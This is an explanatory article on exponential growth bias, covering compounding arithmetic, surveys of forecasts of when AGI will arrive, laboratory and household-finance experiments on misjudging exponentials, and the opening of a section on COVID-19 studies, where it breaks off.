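# Exponential growth bias and forecasts of AI progress

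## What is in dispute, and the arithmetic of compounding

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat exponential growth as linear when judging it intuitively. Someone with the bias who sees a quantity double every year expects it to keep rising by roughly constant amounts, and so forecasts too low. The bias has become one explanation for why artificial intelligence (AI) specialists, especially those at the leading laboratories, have tended to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier than generalist forecasters have. AGI loosely means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, though surveys define it differently.

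Some writers say that the generalists go wrong because of exponential growth bias, an arithmetical error in which people underestimate how quickly a compounding quantity grows. Others say that the generalists understand compounding but doubt that the growth behind recent AI progress will last. Continuation doubt, as used here, is the view, held for stated reasons, that a trend has been exponential so far but will slow. A reader who knows that a late forecast comes from an arithmetical error can correct for it, but continuation doubt is a claim about the world, and assessing it requires evidence about the trend.

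### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. From a starting value x₀, linear growth gives x₀ + n·d after n periods, where d is the fixed gain. Exponential growth gives x₀·gⁿ, where g is the growth factor. An example from a special report on mathematics in Inference has two series that start at 1, one adding 10 at each step and the other doubling. After five steps the linear series is still larger, at 51 compared with 32. After ten steps the linear series is at 101 and the doubling series is at 1,024.

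The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is ln 2 / ln g periods, where g is the factor by which it grows each period. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends two shortcuts. The first is the rule of 72, by which something that grows by x percent a week doubles in about 72/x weeks. The second is that ten doublings make a quantity about 1,000 times larger. The rule of 72 works only for modest rates. A quantity that grows fifteenfold in a year gains 1,400 percent, so the rule gives a doubling time of 19 days, but the true figure is about three months.

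Fifteenfold growth is relevant because the way AI researchers measure progress can produce it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it improves as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so it counts a better method as equivalent to more compute. Suppose, using round numbers, that training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year. How fast the two actually grow, and for how long, is a separate question.

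| Years from start | Multiplying by 15 each year | Adding the first year's gain (14) each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 225 | 29 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 43 |
| 4 | 50,625 | 57 |
| 5 | 759,375 | 71 |

The linear forecast for the end of year five is 71, which is too low by a factor of more than 10,000. Compound growth passes 71 after about 19 months. A forecaster who understands compounding but adds the two growth factors instead of multiplying them makes a smaller error. They get growth of 8x a year and a five-year forecast of 8⁵ = 32,768, which is still 23 times too low.

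A low forecast alone does not show whether the forecaster miscalculated or expects growth to slow. Suppose a forecaster accepts 15x growth for two years, then expects funding for larger training runs to become scarcer, so that compute grows only 2x a year while efficiency keeps growing 3x. Her five-year figure is 15² × 6³ = 48,600, about a sixteenth of the naive extrapolation. Even the answer 71 could come from correct arithmetic if a forecaster expected all growth to stop after 19 months, though that would be a strange thing to expect.

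Suppose AGI required a million times today's effective compute, a number picked purely for illustration. If effective compute grew 15x a year, the wait would be about five years. At 2x a year it would be about twenty, and at 1.5x, thirty-four, so the date is sensitive to the growth rate. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can also shift the forecast date dramatically. If compute instead rose each year by a constant 14 times today's level, the wait would be more than 71,000 years. No panel of forecasters gives answers like that, so if exponential growth bias shapes AGI dates, it must be partial, with people compounding at too small a factor rather than adding a constant.

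Some forecasters do calculate in roughly this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a model that estimates how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would require. They use the term for an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This requirement is hard to estimate, even for someone who knows how to compound. They first set it from the length of programming task that AI systems can complete, but concede that nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

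### Who expects AGI, and when

Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Domain experts are participants chosen for their knowledge of the subject, here usually AI. Both groups took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. The organisers later found the groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

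Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes two XPT questions that bear on AGI. One was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The other was when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four conditions: reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human; answering questions well across diverse fields; solving programming problems at job-interview level; and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

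Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth wave went out in April and May 2026 with a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote words the definition differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened.

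A third question has gone to researchers outside these panels. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked authors at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the latest round dates from December 2024 and had 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

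People in and around the frontier companies expect much faster progress. OpenAI's goal is to build an automated AI researcher, which would fall short of AGI, by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The AI Futures Project, an independent forecasting group, goes further. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

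| Source and survey | Group | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar: XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030; 20.5% by 2050 |
| Hadshar: XPT, 2022 | AI domain experts | Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% by 2030; 46% by 2050 |
| Hadshar: XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | One system meets the four conditions | Median 2060 |
| Hadshar: XPT, 2022 | AI domain experts | One system meets the four conditions | Median 2046 |
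| Portfolio: AI Impacts, December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: LEAP wave 8, 2026 | Superforecasters | Panel agrees AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: LEAP wave 8, 2026 | Experts | Panel agrees AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues: November 2026 | AI Futures Project authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

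The 2022 gap is real, but the 9 percent figure comes from only five domain experts. The median across experts of all kinds, including specialists in nuclear and biological risk, was 3 percent. Despite discussion during the tournament, the spread of the domain experts' estimates on the Bostrom question roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42 percent.

Forecast dates depend at least as much on the definition used as on who is forecasting. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task, the 50 percent date was 2042. When it asked when they could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. XPT superforecasters gave a one-in-five chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap systems that fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, they gave only a 13 percent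 chance of AGI by 2070. The same survey asked about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that lifts world output by more than 15 percent in a year. Superforecasters gave TAI a 3.8 percent chance by 2070, and domain experts gave it 15 percent.

In LEAP the order of the groups is reversed, with the superforecasters' median date three years earlier than the experts'. That gap is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, since their median forecast gives a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25 percent chance of a date after 2065. Both medians also exclude the possibility that the panel never agrees on AGI this century, which both groups put at about 20 percent. Including it moves the experts' 50 percent date to somewhere in the late 2050s, by a rough interpolation. Forecasts of what other people will agree on also need careful handling. According to comments under the Forecasting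 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report of an earlier question framed that way.

Even so, this panel no longer divides simply into generalists who forecast late dates and specialists who forecast early ones. Asked when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success, superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Failure to grasp compounding is now a more plausible explanation for late dates from the public than from superforecasters. The institute's posts on the next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, contain no new AGI date.

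The gap between the panel and the laboratories has not closed in the same way. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, noted that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. Since then, forecasters who already expected early arrival have moved their dates even earlier. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at its historical pace, in one year. According to Zvi, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved his median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 below half.

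### The case that forecasters misjudge exponentials

Julian Schrittwieser, who works on Anthropic's technical staff and previously worked at DeepMind, argued in an essay of 27 September 2025 that people were misjudging AI's growth. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* recounts that he compared talk of an AI bubble and a slowdown with the early reaction to COVID-19. He wrote that the pandemic's timing and scale were "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends" long before politicians, journalists and most public commentators recognized them. He then presented results from several evaluation frameworks that showed AI capabilities still improving exponentially.

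The argument is that people judge a technology by what it can do now, and early in an exponential process the present level is a poor guide to what is coming. In the fifteenfold example, 93 percent of the five-year total arrives in the fifth year. An observer at the end of year four has seen four years of steady, rapid growth but less than a tenth of the eventual amount. He will probably think the technology is not yet important, and a year later he will be badly surprised. Early in the pandemic, commentators could learn much more from the doubling time than from a count of a few hundred cases. On this view, sceptics of AI make the same mistake when they point to what today's systems get wrong.

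Even people who follow AI for a living can show exponential growth bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his own forecasts, which were higher than most and still too low. He admits that he had not fully appreciated how steady progress works on a logarithmic scale, where a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. This is exponential growth bias in almost pure form. But Todd gives another reason his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast halfway between the two. This hedge came from uncertainty about the trend, not from misjudging exponential growth, and it may have been sensible given the information he had.

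Read observes in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* that comparisons with COVID-19 have since become common among AI enthusiasts. The comparison supports half of Schrittwieser's case by showing that a small present level is no reason for calm when the doubling time is short. It gives much less support to the other half, because it cannot show how long the doubling will go on. COVID-19 itself did not keep growing exponentially, since an epidemic slows as people change their behaviour and as the virus runs out of people to infect.

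### The case that exponentials meet limits

Growth of this kind depends on a finite supply of something, such as susceptible people, money, electricity or data. The usual model is the S-curve, also called logistic or sigmoid growth, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. In the standard logistic equation, the proportional growth rate at size x is r(1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate and K is the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, the rate stays close to r and the curve is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the rate falls towards zero.

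Forecasters get little warning that an S-curve is about to level off. If the fifteenfold example has a ceiling of one million, the S-curve stands at about 3,364 after three years and the pure exponential at 3,375. No real measurement of AI progress could detect that difference of a third of one percent. By the end of year five, the S-curve is 43 percent below the exponential and about to level off. One XPT team similarly argued in its written rationale that anyone still in the exponential phase of an S-curve has no way to determine where the inflection point will be. The team added that earlier machine learning methods had also dramatically expanded what was possible and then run into their limits, a pattern that simply extending a trend line conceals.

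Hadshar collects other reasons from the teams. Current methods may need a further breakthrough that more computing power cannot provide. Training data may run short, since most human behaviour has never been digitized. The last part of a problem can be the hardest, and one team cited driverless cars, where the first 90 percent of the problem took about 10 percent of the work. Several teams mentioned the poor record of confident AI predictions, including those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A forecaster can calculate exactly where an exponential trend leads and still give a lower number for any of these reasons, because she does not think the trend will hold.

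The S-curve argument does not establish when growth will slow. If the data cannot reveal the ceiling, they cannot show that it is near, and it was as true in 1975 as it is now that exponential growth in computing must end. A doubter who wants to make a definite forecast needs something more specific, such as an estimate of when budgets or chip supply will run out. Without that, continuation doubt justifies wide uncertainty and some shift towards later dates, but hardly a confident late date.

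Forecasters can also predict a late date for AGI without disputing the trend, if they expect benchmark scores to keep climbing but think the scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a company founder who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. Naam makes a similar argument from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. By his reading, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular extrapolations implied. If he is right, the extrapolators did the compounding correctly but applied it to the wrong quantity.

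### What each explanation predicts

An experiment can separate the two explanations most clearly by removing uncertainty about the world. The experimenter tells participants the growth rate and that it will hold, then asks for the value some periods later. People whose low forecasts come only from that uncertainty should now come close to the right answer. People with exponential growth bias should still answer too low, and by a larger factor the further ahead they have to look. Their answers should also shift when the experimenter describes the same process differently, for example by its doubling time instead of its percentage growth. Doubts about the world would not explain that shift, because the facts are the same under both descriptions.

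Outside the laboratory, the range of a forecaster's errors can help distinguish exponential growth bias from continuation doubt. The bias is not specific to AI, so people who have it should give low forecasts for every compounding quantity, from infections to debts to training compute. Continuation doubt should be more selective. A forecaster who thinks that spending on training runs will stall may still expect the trend in algorithmic efficiency to continue, and her forecasts should reflect that difference.

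People who doubt that the trend will continue should also be able to say what will slow it, and their forecasts should match that explanation. If a team writes that budgets will run out in three years, its forecasts should follow the exponential for three years and fall below it afterwards. A linearized forecast falls below the trend almost at once. In the table above, it reaches only 29 in the second year, while the trend reaches 225. The shape of a forecast can therefore reveal more than the written explanation. People are good at finding respectable reasons for a number they have already reached by intuition, so a written reason counts for less when the forecast does not fit it.

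Using outcomes to distinguish continuation doubt from bias takes a record across many trends, including some that stalled. If the doubt reflects real insight, doubters should forecast low on trends that stall and close to the mark on trends that continue. Biased forecasters will forecast low on both, and will look wise by accident when a trend stalls. A run of low forecasts on trends that continued is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because a careful forecaster who saw a one-in-three risk of a slowdown would also have lowered her forecasts and looked just as wrong.

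## Experiments on how people extrapolate exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extrapolate exponential growth. In the early experiments, participants saw a few numbers or a curve and had to judge how fast the quantity was growing. Later studies of household finance gave people the growth rate and asked only for the resulting amount. People guessed too low in both kinds of task, apparently because those in the early experiments misjudged the speed of growth and many in the household studies used the wrong formula. Knowing the compound-interest formula keeps a forecaster from using the wrong one, but it does not help her judge how fast a trend is rising.

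### Guessing the next numbers in a series

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the earliest known experiment in 1975. Participants saw a yearly index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated its value five years later by intuition. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half the correct value.

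Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), restate the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to people's extrapolations. In this model, people extend a series that multiplies by e^b each year as if it multiplied by α·e^(βb). Here β is the share of the growth exponent that a person takes into account, and α is the person's willingness to name large numbers, whatever the growth rate. Someone who judges growth correctly has α = β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

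With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a person expects the index to grow by 22 percent a year, although it has been growing by 172 percent. The person therefore predicts about 403 after five years, whereas the correct value is 22,026, about 55 times as high. Even adding the last yearly gain of 93 five more times would give a higher forecast, 613. Participants differed mainly in α, but an α of 1.2 would raise the forecast only to about 1,000.

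Wagenaar and Sagaria also asked some people to fill in the intermediate years. These participants did no better, and they applied the same multiplier at each step. They seem to have known that the series grew by multiplication but used too small a factor. This partial form of the bias could affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers found that people judged the factor less well when they had more data. They gave 128 psychology undergraduates at Leiden three, five or seven numbers from the same stretch of the same curve, with 20 seconds for each problem. In the instructions, they mentioned pollution, inflation and energy consumption, and asked what value the process would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". The table shows the slowest-growing series. Its typical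 answers are calculated from the study's model, using the study's fitted values.

| Numbers shown | Series | Simplest polynomial | Typical answer | Exponential answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 20, 148 | 737 | about 780 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 2,625 | about 440 | about 8,100 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | 4,035 | about 320 | about 8,100 |

Extra points lowered the forecasts, contrary to the theory tested in the polynomial column. The psychologist G. V. Jones had suggested that people fit the simplest polynomial that passes through the points. That curve is a parabola for three points and rises more steeply for five or seven, so extra points should have raised the forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers thought that people instead look at the first few gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the same stretch contains more points. In the table, the first gap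 is 17 with three numbers, 4 with five and 2 with seven.

Showing fewer numbers did not make participants more sensitive to growth. The fitted β stayed close to zero in all three conditions, and only α changed. People who saw three numbers sensed that the answer would be large, but they were no better at telling fast growth from slow. The fastest series ran from 5 to 2,981 and should have gone on to about 1.8 million. The same model implies that people who saw five of its numbers typically answered about 10,400. That is too low by a factor of about 170, compared with 19 for the slowest series.

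Each condition had only 16 to 21 students. When the number of years covered rose along with the number of data points, the forecasts moved in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that extra points do not help. The evidence is too weak to suggest that a forecaster with ten years of data should discard half of it.

People might underestimate growth partly because they see it as numbers, since someone who is poor at arithmetic may be good at judging what they can see. Wagenaar and Timmers examined growth without numbers in three experiments, published in 1979 as the "pond-and-duckweed problem". The name comes from an old riddle about a weed that doubles its cover every day. If it fills the pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and less than one percent on day 23. Participants still underestimated growth, and extra observations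 again made their forecasts worse. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023), in its review of earlier work, lists this direct, non-numerical presentation among the methods that failed to reduce the bias.

People extrapolated falling series much better than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students in Utrecht sequences such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and asked some of them for the value five years later if nothing stopped the decline. The right answer for this sequence is 3. The best quarter of these students answered about correctly, and the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65. Only the weakest quarter did about as badly as people had with rising series. The study's practical idea was that officials could help the public better grasp a rise in crime by reporting it as a shrinking average time between crimes.

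A second experiment weakens the objection that people reasonably find a decline towards zero more believable than endless growth. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 27 students graphs with two curves, one rising and one falling, and asked which would reach the edge first. Both curves would reach it at the same moment, but in 67 percent of their choices the students picked the curve that started steep and flattened later over the one that started flat and steepened. They did so about equally often whether the flattening curve was rising or falling, which a belief that growth runs into limits would not explain. They were misled because the steep part of the other curve had not yet appeared.

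### When people know the growth rate

Household finance offers a cleaner test, because a loan or savings account usually has a stated interest rate. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman brought the study of exponential growth bias into economics in 2009. They used the 1977 and 1983 rounds of the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which asked people to estimate the interest rate implied by a loan and its repayments.

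*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) summarizes a study by Stango and Zinman in which 98 percent of people underestimated the interest rate on a debt when they knew its size and its monthly repayments over a year. People who made larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, but no more or less long-term debt. They also held less of their portfolio in stocks, saved less and had lower net worth. In a later study, Stango and Zinman found that the most and least biased borrowers paid more similar rates when the law required lenders to disclose annual rates and the authorities enforced it.

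But the 98 percent figure is poor evidence about compounding. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year. She pays $200 in interest, which looks like a rate of 20 percent. The true rate is about 2.9 percent a month, or 35 percent a year before compounding, because she owes the full $1,000 only during the first month. Compounding raises it to about 41 percent, so most of the error comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks. Levy and Tasoff also object that the survey had only one such question, that it did not pay people for accuracy and that answers depend on beliefs about what loans usually cost.

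Their own experiment avoided these problems. They invited 990 members of a nationally representative US panel, and 569 took part. Participants compared two assets and stated what starting value of one would make both worth the same at the end. The main set had ten such questions. The first compared $100 growing at 10 percent per period for 20 periods with an asset that did not grow, so the answer was what the $100 would become. Each answer within 10 percent of the truth earned 80 cents, and less accurate ones earned smaller amounts or nothing. Participants had a week to finish at home, and the instructions did not forbid calculators, spreadsheets or help from friends.

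Levy and Tasoff measured each person's accuracy with a single parameter, a. In their model, the perceived value of one unit after T periods is

∏(1 + a·iₛ) + ∑(1 − a)·iₛ,

where iₛ is the interest rate in period s, and both the product and the sum run over all T periods. At a constant rate i this becomes (1 + a·i)^T + T·(1 − a)·i. When a = 1, the sum disappears and the person compounds correctly. When a = 0, the product equals 1 and she adds simple interest. In between, she acts as if part of the interest went into an account that compounds at the reduced rate a·i and the rest went under a mattress.

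For $100 at 10 percent per period over 20 periods, exact compounding gives 100 × 1.1²⁰ = $673, and simple interest gives $300. A person with accuracy a = 0.5 perceives the value as 100 × (1.05²⁰ + 20 × 0.05), or about $365. This is much closer to the linear answer than to the correct one, and the underestimate grows with time.

| Periods at 10 percent | Correct value of $100 (a = 1) | Perceived at a = 0.5 | Perceived at a = 0 |
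|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $259 | $213 | $200 |
| 20 | $673 | $365 | $300 |
| 40 | $4,526 | $904 | $500 |

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, instead describe Levy and Tasoff's model as a weighted average of the exponential and linear answers. That version would give $486 after 20 periods at a = 0.5, and a person with that value of a would never guess below half the true value. In Levy and Tasoff's equation, the perceived growth rate is too low, so the true value exceeds the forecast by an ever larger factor.

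Bias was widespread. Of the 561 people with an estimate of a, 33 percent had a value within 0.001 of zero, and only 4 percent were fully accurate. The median a was 0.53 in the paper's results section, though its introduction gives 0.6. A person at either value would expect the $100 to grow to about $375 to $400 after 20 periods. The estimates were fairly stable. Among people in the control group who had an a of zero on the first set of questions, 62 percent did so again on a second set.

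Two other results suggest that participants' errors came from compounding. When the asset grew at 4 percent for a single period, with nothing to compound, about three-quarters of participants correctly answered $104. The older Wagenaar model predicts an error even in that case. In another question, the interest rate alternated between a gain and a loss that exactly cancelled out, as a 25 percent rise and a 20 percent fall would. 58 percent of participants thought the asset would grow and only 22 percent thought it would shrink, as we would expect if people average the two rates instead of compounding them.

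In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), McKenzie and Liersch found a similar error over a longer period. Most of their participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years. Levy and Tasoff found that people who made the error tended to have less money. Comparing people of similar income, age and education, they estimated that someone with a = 1 had between 55 and 90 percent more in savings and investments than someone with a = 0. They had financial records for 296 participants and caution that the figures do not establish cause. The effect could also run the other way, since managing more money may teach people how interest works.

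The model gives a rough estimate of how much later a partial bias could make the date in a forecast of AI progress. At fifteenfold growth a year, the millionfold increase in effective compute from the earlier example takes 5.1 years. Someone with a = 0.5 who thinks in yearly steps would perceive growth of about 8x a year and expect to wait 6.6 years. If the same person thought of the growth as 25 percent a month, they would expect to wait 9.7 years, because shorter periods give more chances to neglect compounding. Levy and Tasoff point out that lenders have a reason to exploit this by quoting rates over short periods, and that a leading British payday lender advertised its loans at "1 percent per day". Fifteenfold growth a year is far beyond the rates they tested, so these waiting times are only illustrative. The times suggest that a bias of ordinary size would push the forecast date for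 rapid growth back by a few years, and that only people near a = 0 would forecast an absurdly late date.

### Who shows the bias

General education offers little protection. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between *a* and education, age, race or sex. The evidence on mathematical training is thinner than some summaries imply. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) write in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* that the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. They cite two papers for this. In one, Levy and Tasoff recorded how far people had gone in school but not what they had studied. In the other, Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer compared laypeople with experts. According to readers discussing the second study at Econlib (2009), it asked how much national income would rise over 25 years if the economy grew by 5 percent a year. The answer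 is 239 percent, while someone who adds 5 points a year gets 125.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues tested the effect of mathematical training more directly. They compared 47 students of foreign languages, who took no mathematics at university, with 48 students of computer science, who had taken a good deal. All of them made predictions from graphs of invented epidemic data. The two groups did equally badly at first. After a short lesson on exponential growth and graph scales, both improved, but the computer scientists improved more. Their mathematical training seems to have helped them learn from the lesson.

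Other studies give mixed results on whether knowledge or experience helps. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, and those who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less. Wagenaar and Sagaria found no such advantage in 1975. Experience with growth processes did raise their participants' α, according to Timmers and Wagenaar, but had little effect on β. Experienced people had apparently learned to expect large answers without becoming better at judging the growth itself. Similarly, years of being surprised by AI progress might teach a specialist to forecast high. This would improve her forecasts while the trend lasted, even if she could not tell a fast trend from a slightly slower one.

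Knowing about the bias does not eliminate it either. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele surveyed Swiss university students outside science and engineering. They asked one group of 116 how many people would be infected after 30 days if a disease with 974 cases grew by 26 percent a day. The right answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, which corresponds to an a of about 0.3 in Levy and Tasoff's model. Yet 83 percent of this group said that most other participants had probably answered too low. A second group did better when the same question was phrased in doubling times, although two-thirds still underestimated.

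People also overrate their own skill at these problems. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (2017, *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*) found that participants were overconfident in their ability to answer questions on exponential growth and to use a spreadsheet to answer them. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*) offered participants paid help with the arithmetic. The amount participants were willing to pay was barely related to how much the help would improve their answers. Cordes and colleagues concluded that participants did not understand how much of their error was arithmetic and how much was conceptual, such as choosing the wrong formula, which help with arithmetic cannot fix.

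Attempts to correct the bias through feedback and teaching have had mixed results. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate. The graph made no measurable difference, even though it almost showed the answer to the simplest questions. Levy and Tasoff suggest that the people who could have used the graph were already using better tools. More intensive help may work, since in rural China a face-to-face explanation of compounding, combined with financial advice, had a large effect on how much people saved.

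Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that breaking the problem into steps has helped in some studies, but it did not help Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants. The type of task may explain the difference. People who know that a debt grows by 10 percent a year can calculate each year's balance and reach the right total, but if they have to judge the growth factor by eye and judge it too low, they will repeat the error at every step.

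Calculators help the people who use them. Only 6% of Levy and Tasoff's participants reported using one online, even though everyone had a week to answer and would have earned more by being accurate. The median a was 0.96 for those who used one and 0.56 for those who did not. Some of that gap is probably self-selection, because people who think of using a calculator may already understand the problem better.

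Superforecasters should do better than the participants in these experiments, but none of the studies described here tested them. Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who studied the forecasting tournaments that first identified superforecasters, found that superforecasters scored higher than other forecasters on numeracy tests. These tests mostly measure skill with probabilities, percentages and proportions, which may not carry over to compounding. In Levy and Tasoff's sample, failing the simple one-period interest question was almost unrelated to a, with a correlation of 0.04, but that question is much easier than a proper numeracy test, so the comparison is loose.

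The working habits of superforecasters are probably a better reason to expect accuracy. Forecasters in the XPT had months to work, spreadsheets, and teammates to check their work. Someone who routinely writes down a growth rate and multiplies will not treat compound interest as simple interest, so it would be surprising if many superforecasters had an a near zero. They might still choose too low a growth rate after glancing at a chart, as Wagenaar's students did. Testing superforecasters directly would be cheap and more informative about forecasters' AGI dates than another study of undergraduates.

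### How far the experiments reach

Most of these tasks prevented people from calculating. Timmers and Wagenaar told participants not to apply formal mathematical rules and allowed 30 seconds a problem, and Schonger and Sele asked people to answer without calculators or other aids. This makes sense in a study of intuition, but it exaggerates the error to expect from a careful forecaster. Intuition could still affect a careful forecast when the forecaster checks whether a calculated result feels reasonable. Someone who correctly calculates five years of fifteenfold growth may well distrust so large a number and lower it. None of these experiments measured how often people do this.

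Another difficulty is that the experimenters chose exponential series and counted any lower answer as a mistake. Participants in Wagenaar's experiments had to infer exponential growth from a few numbers, which are also consistent with other patterns. For example, the simplest polynomial that passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 gives 2,625 where the exponential gives about 8,100. Participants also had some reason not to assume a fixed growth factor, because most of the other series in the 1978 experiment were exponentials with a constant of about 100, 200 or 300 added. This ambiguity can explain part of the shortfall but not most of it, since the typical answer of about 440 was only a sixth of the polynomial's value.

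Some of Wagenaar's students may also have doubted that the growth would last, even though the experimenters told them to assume that nothing would interfere. People do not always set aside what they know when told to. Psychologists who study forecasting by judgement have found that people tend to expect both rising and falling trends to weaken, a habit known as trend damping. This habit may come from experience of S-curves, and it may be sensible to expect a slowdown when nobody has explained what is driving the growth.

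Ciccione and colleagues found that participants extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias. This is evidence against a general habit of expecting trends to weaken, which should have lowered those forecasts as well. People may still doubt exponential growth in particular, which would be reasonable, since steady exponential growth requires ever larger additions, while linear growth requires only constant ones.

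Doubt that growth would continue is a poor explanation for the household-finance results. Levy and Tasoff's participants knew the interest rate and the number of periods, and the question involved no economy or epidemic that could slow down. Doubt should have spread their answers over many values below the correct one, but a third of participants gave answers that matched simple interest almost exactly, such as $300 for the first question. They had evidently used the wrong formula. Asking about growth that has already happened also excludes doubt. Lammers, Crusius and Gast did this in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), which asked about coronavirus cases over the previous five days.

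Laboratory tasks also cannot show whether some caution about exponential growth is useful in practice. Every series in them continues exactly as before, so allowing for a slowdown always makes a participant's forecast less accurate.

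## Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic

For much of March 2020, reported US cases of COVID-19 doubled every two or three days. By mid-April, they took about eleven days to double. The pandemic therefore offers an example of an exponential process that slowed down while people were forecasting it, which the laboratory tasks could not provide.

Research from the pandemic provides good evidence that people misjudged exponential growth, modest evidence that explaining the arithmetic changed their attitudes, and weak evidence of any effect on behaviour, such as misjudgement making people less careful. Writers who cite this research often fail to distinguish these claims.

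### How people judged the growth

In the second half of March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran the three experiments in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each day from 17 to 21 March.

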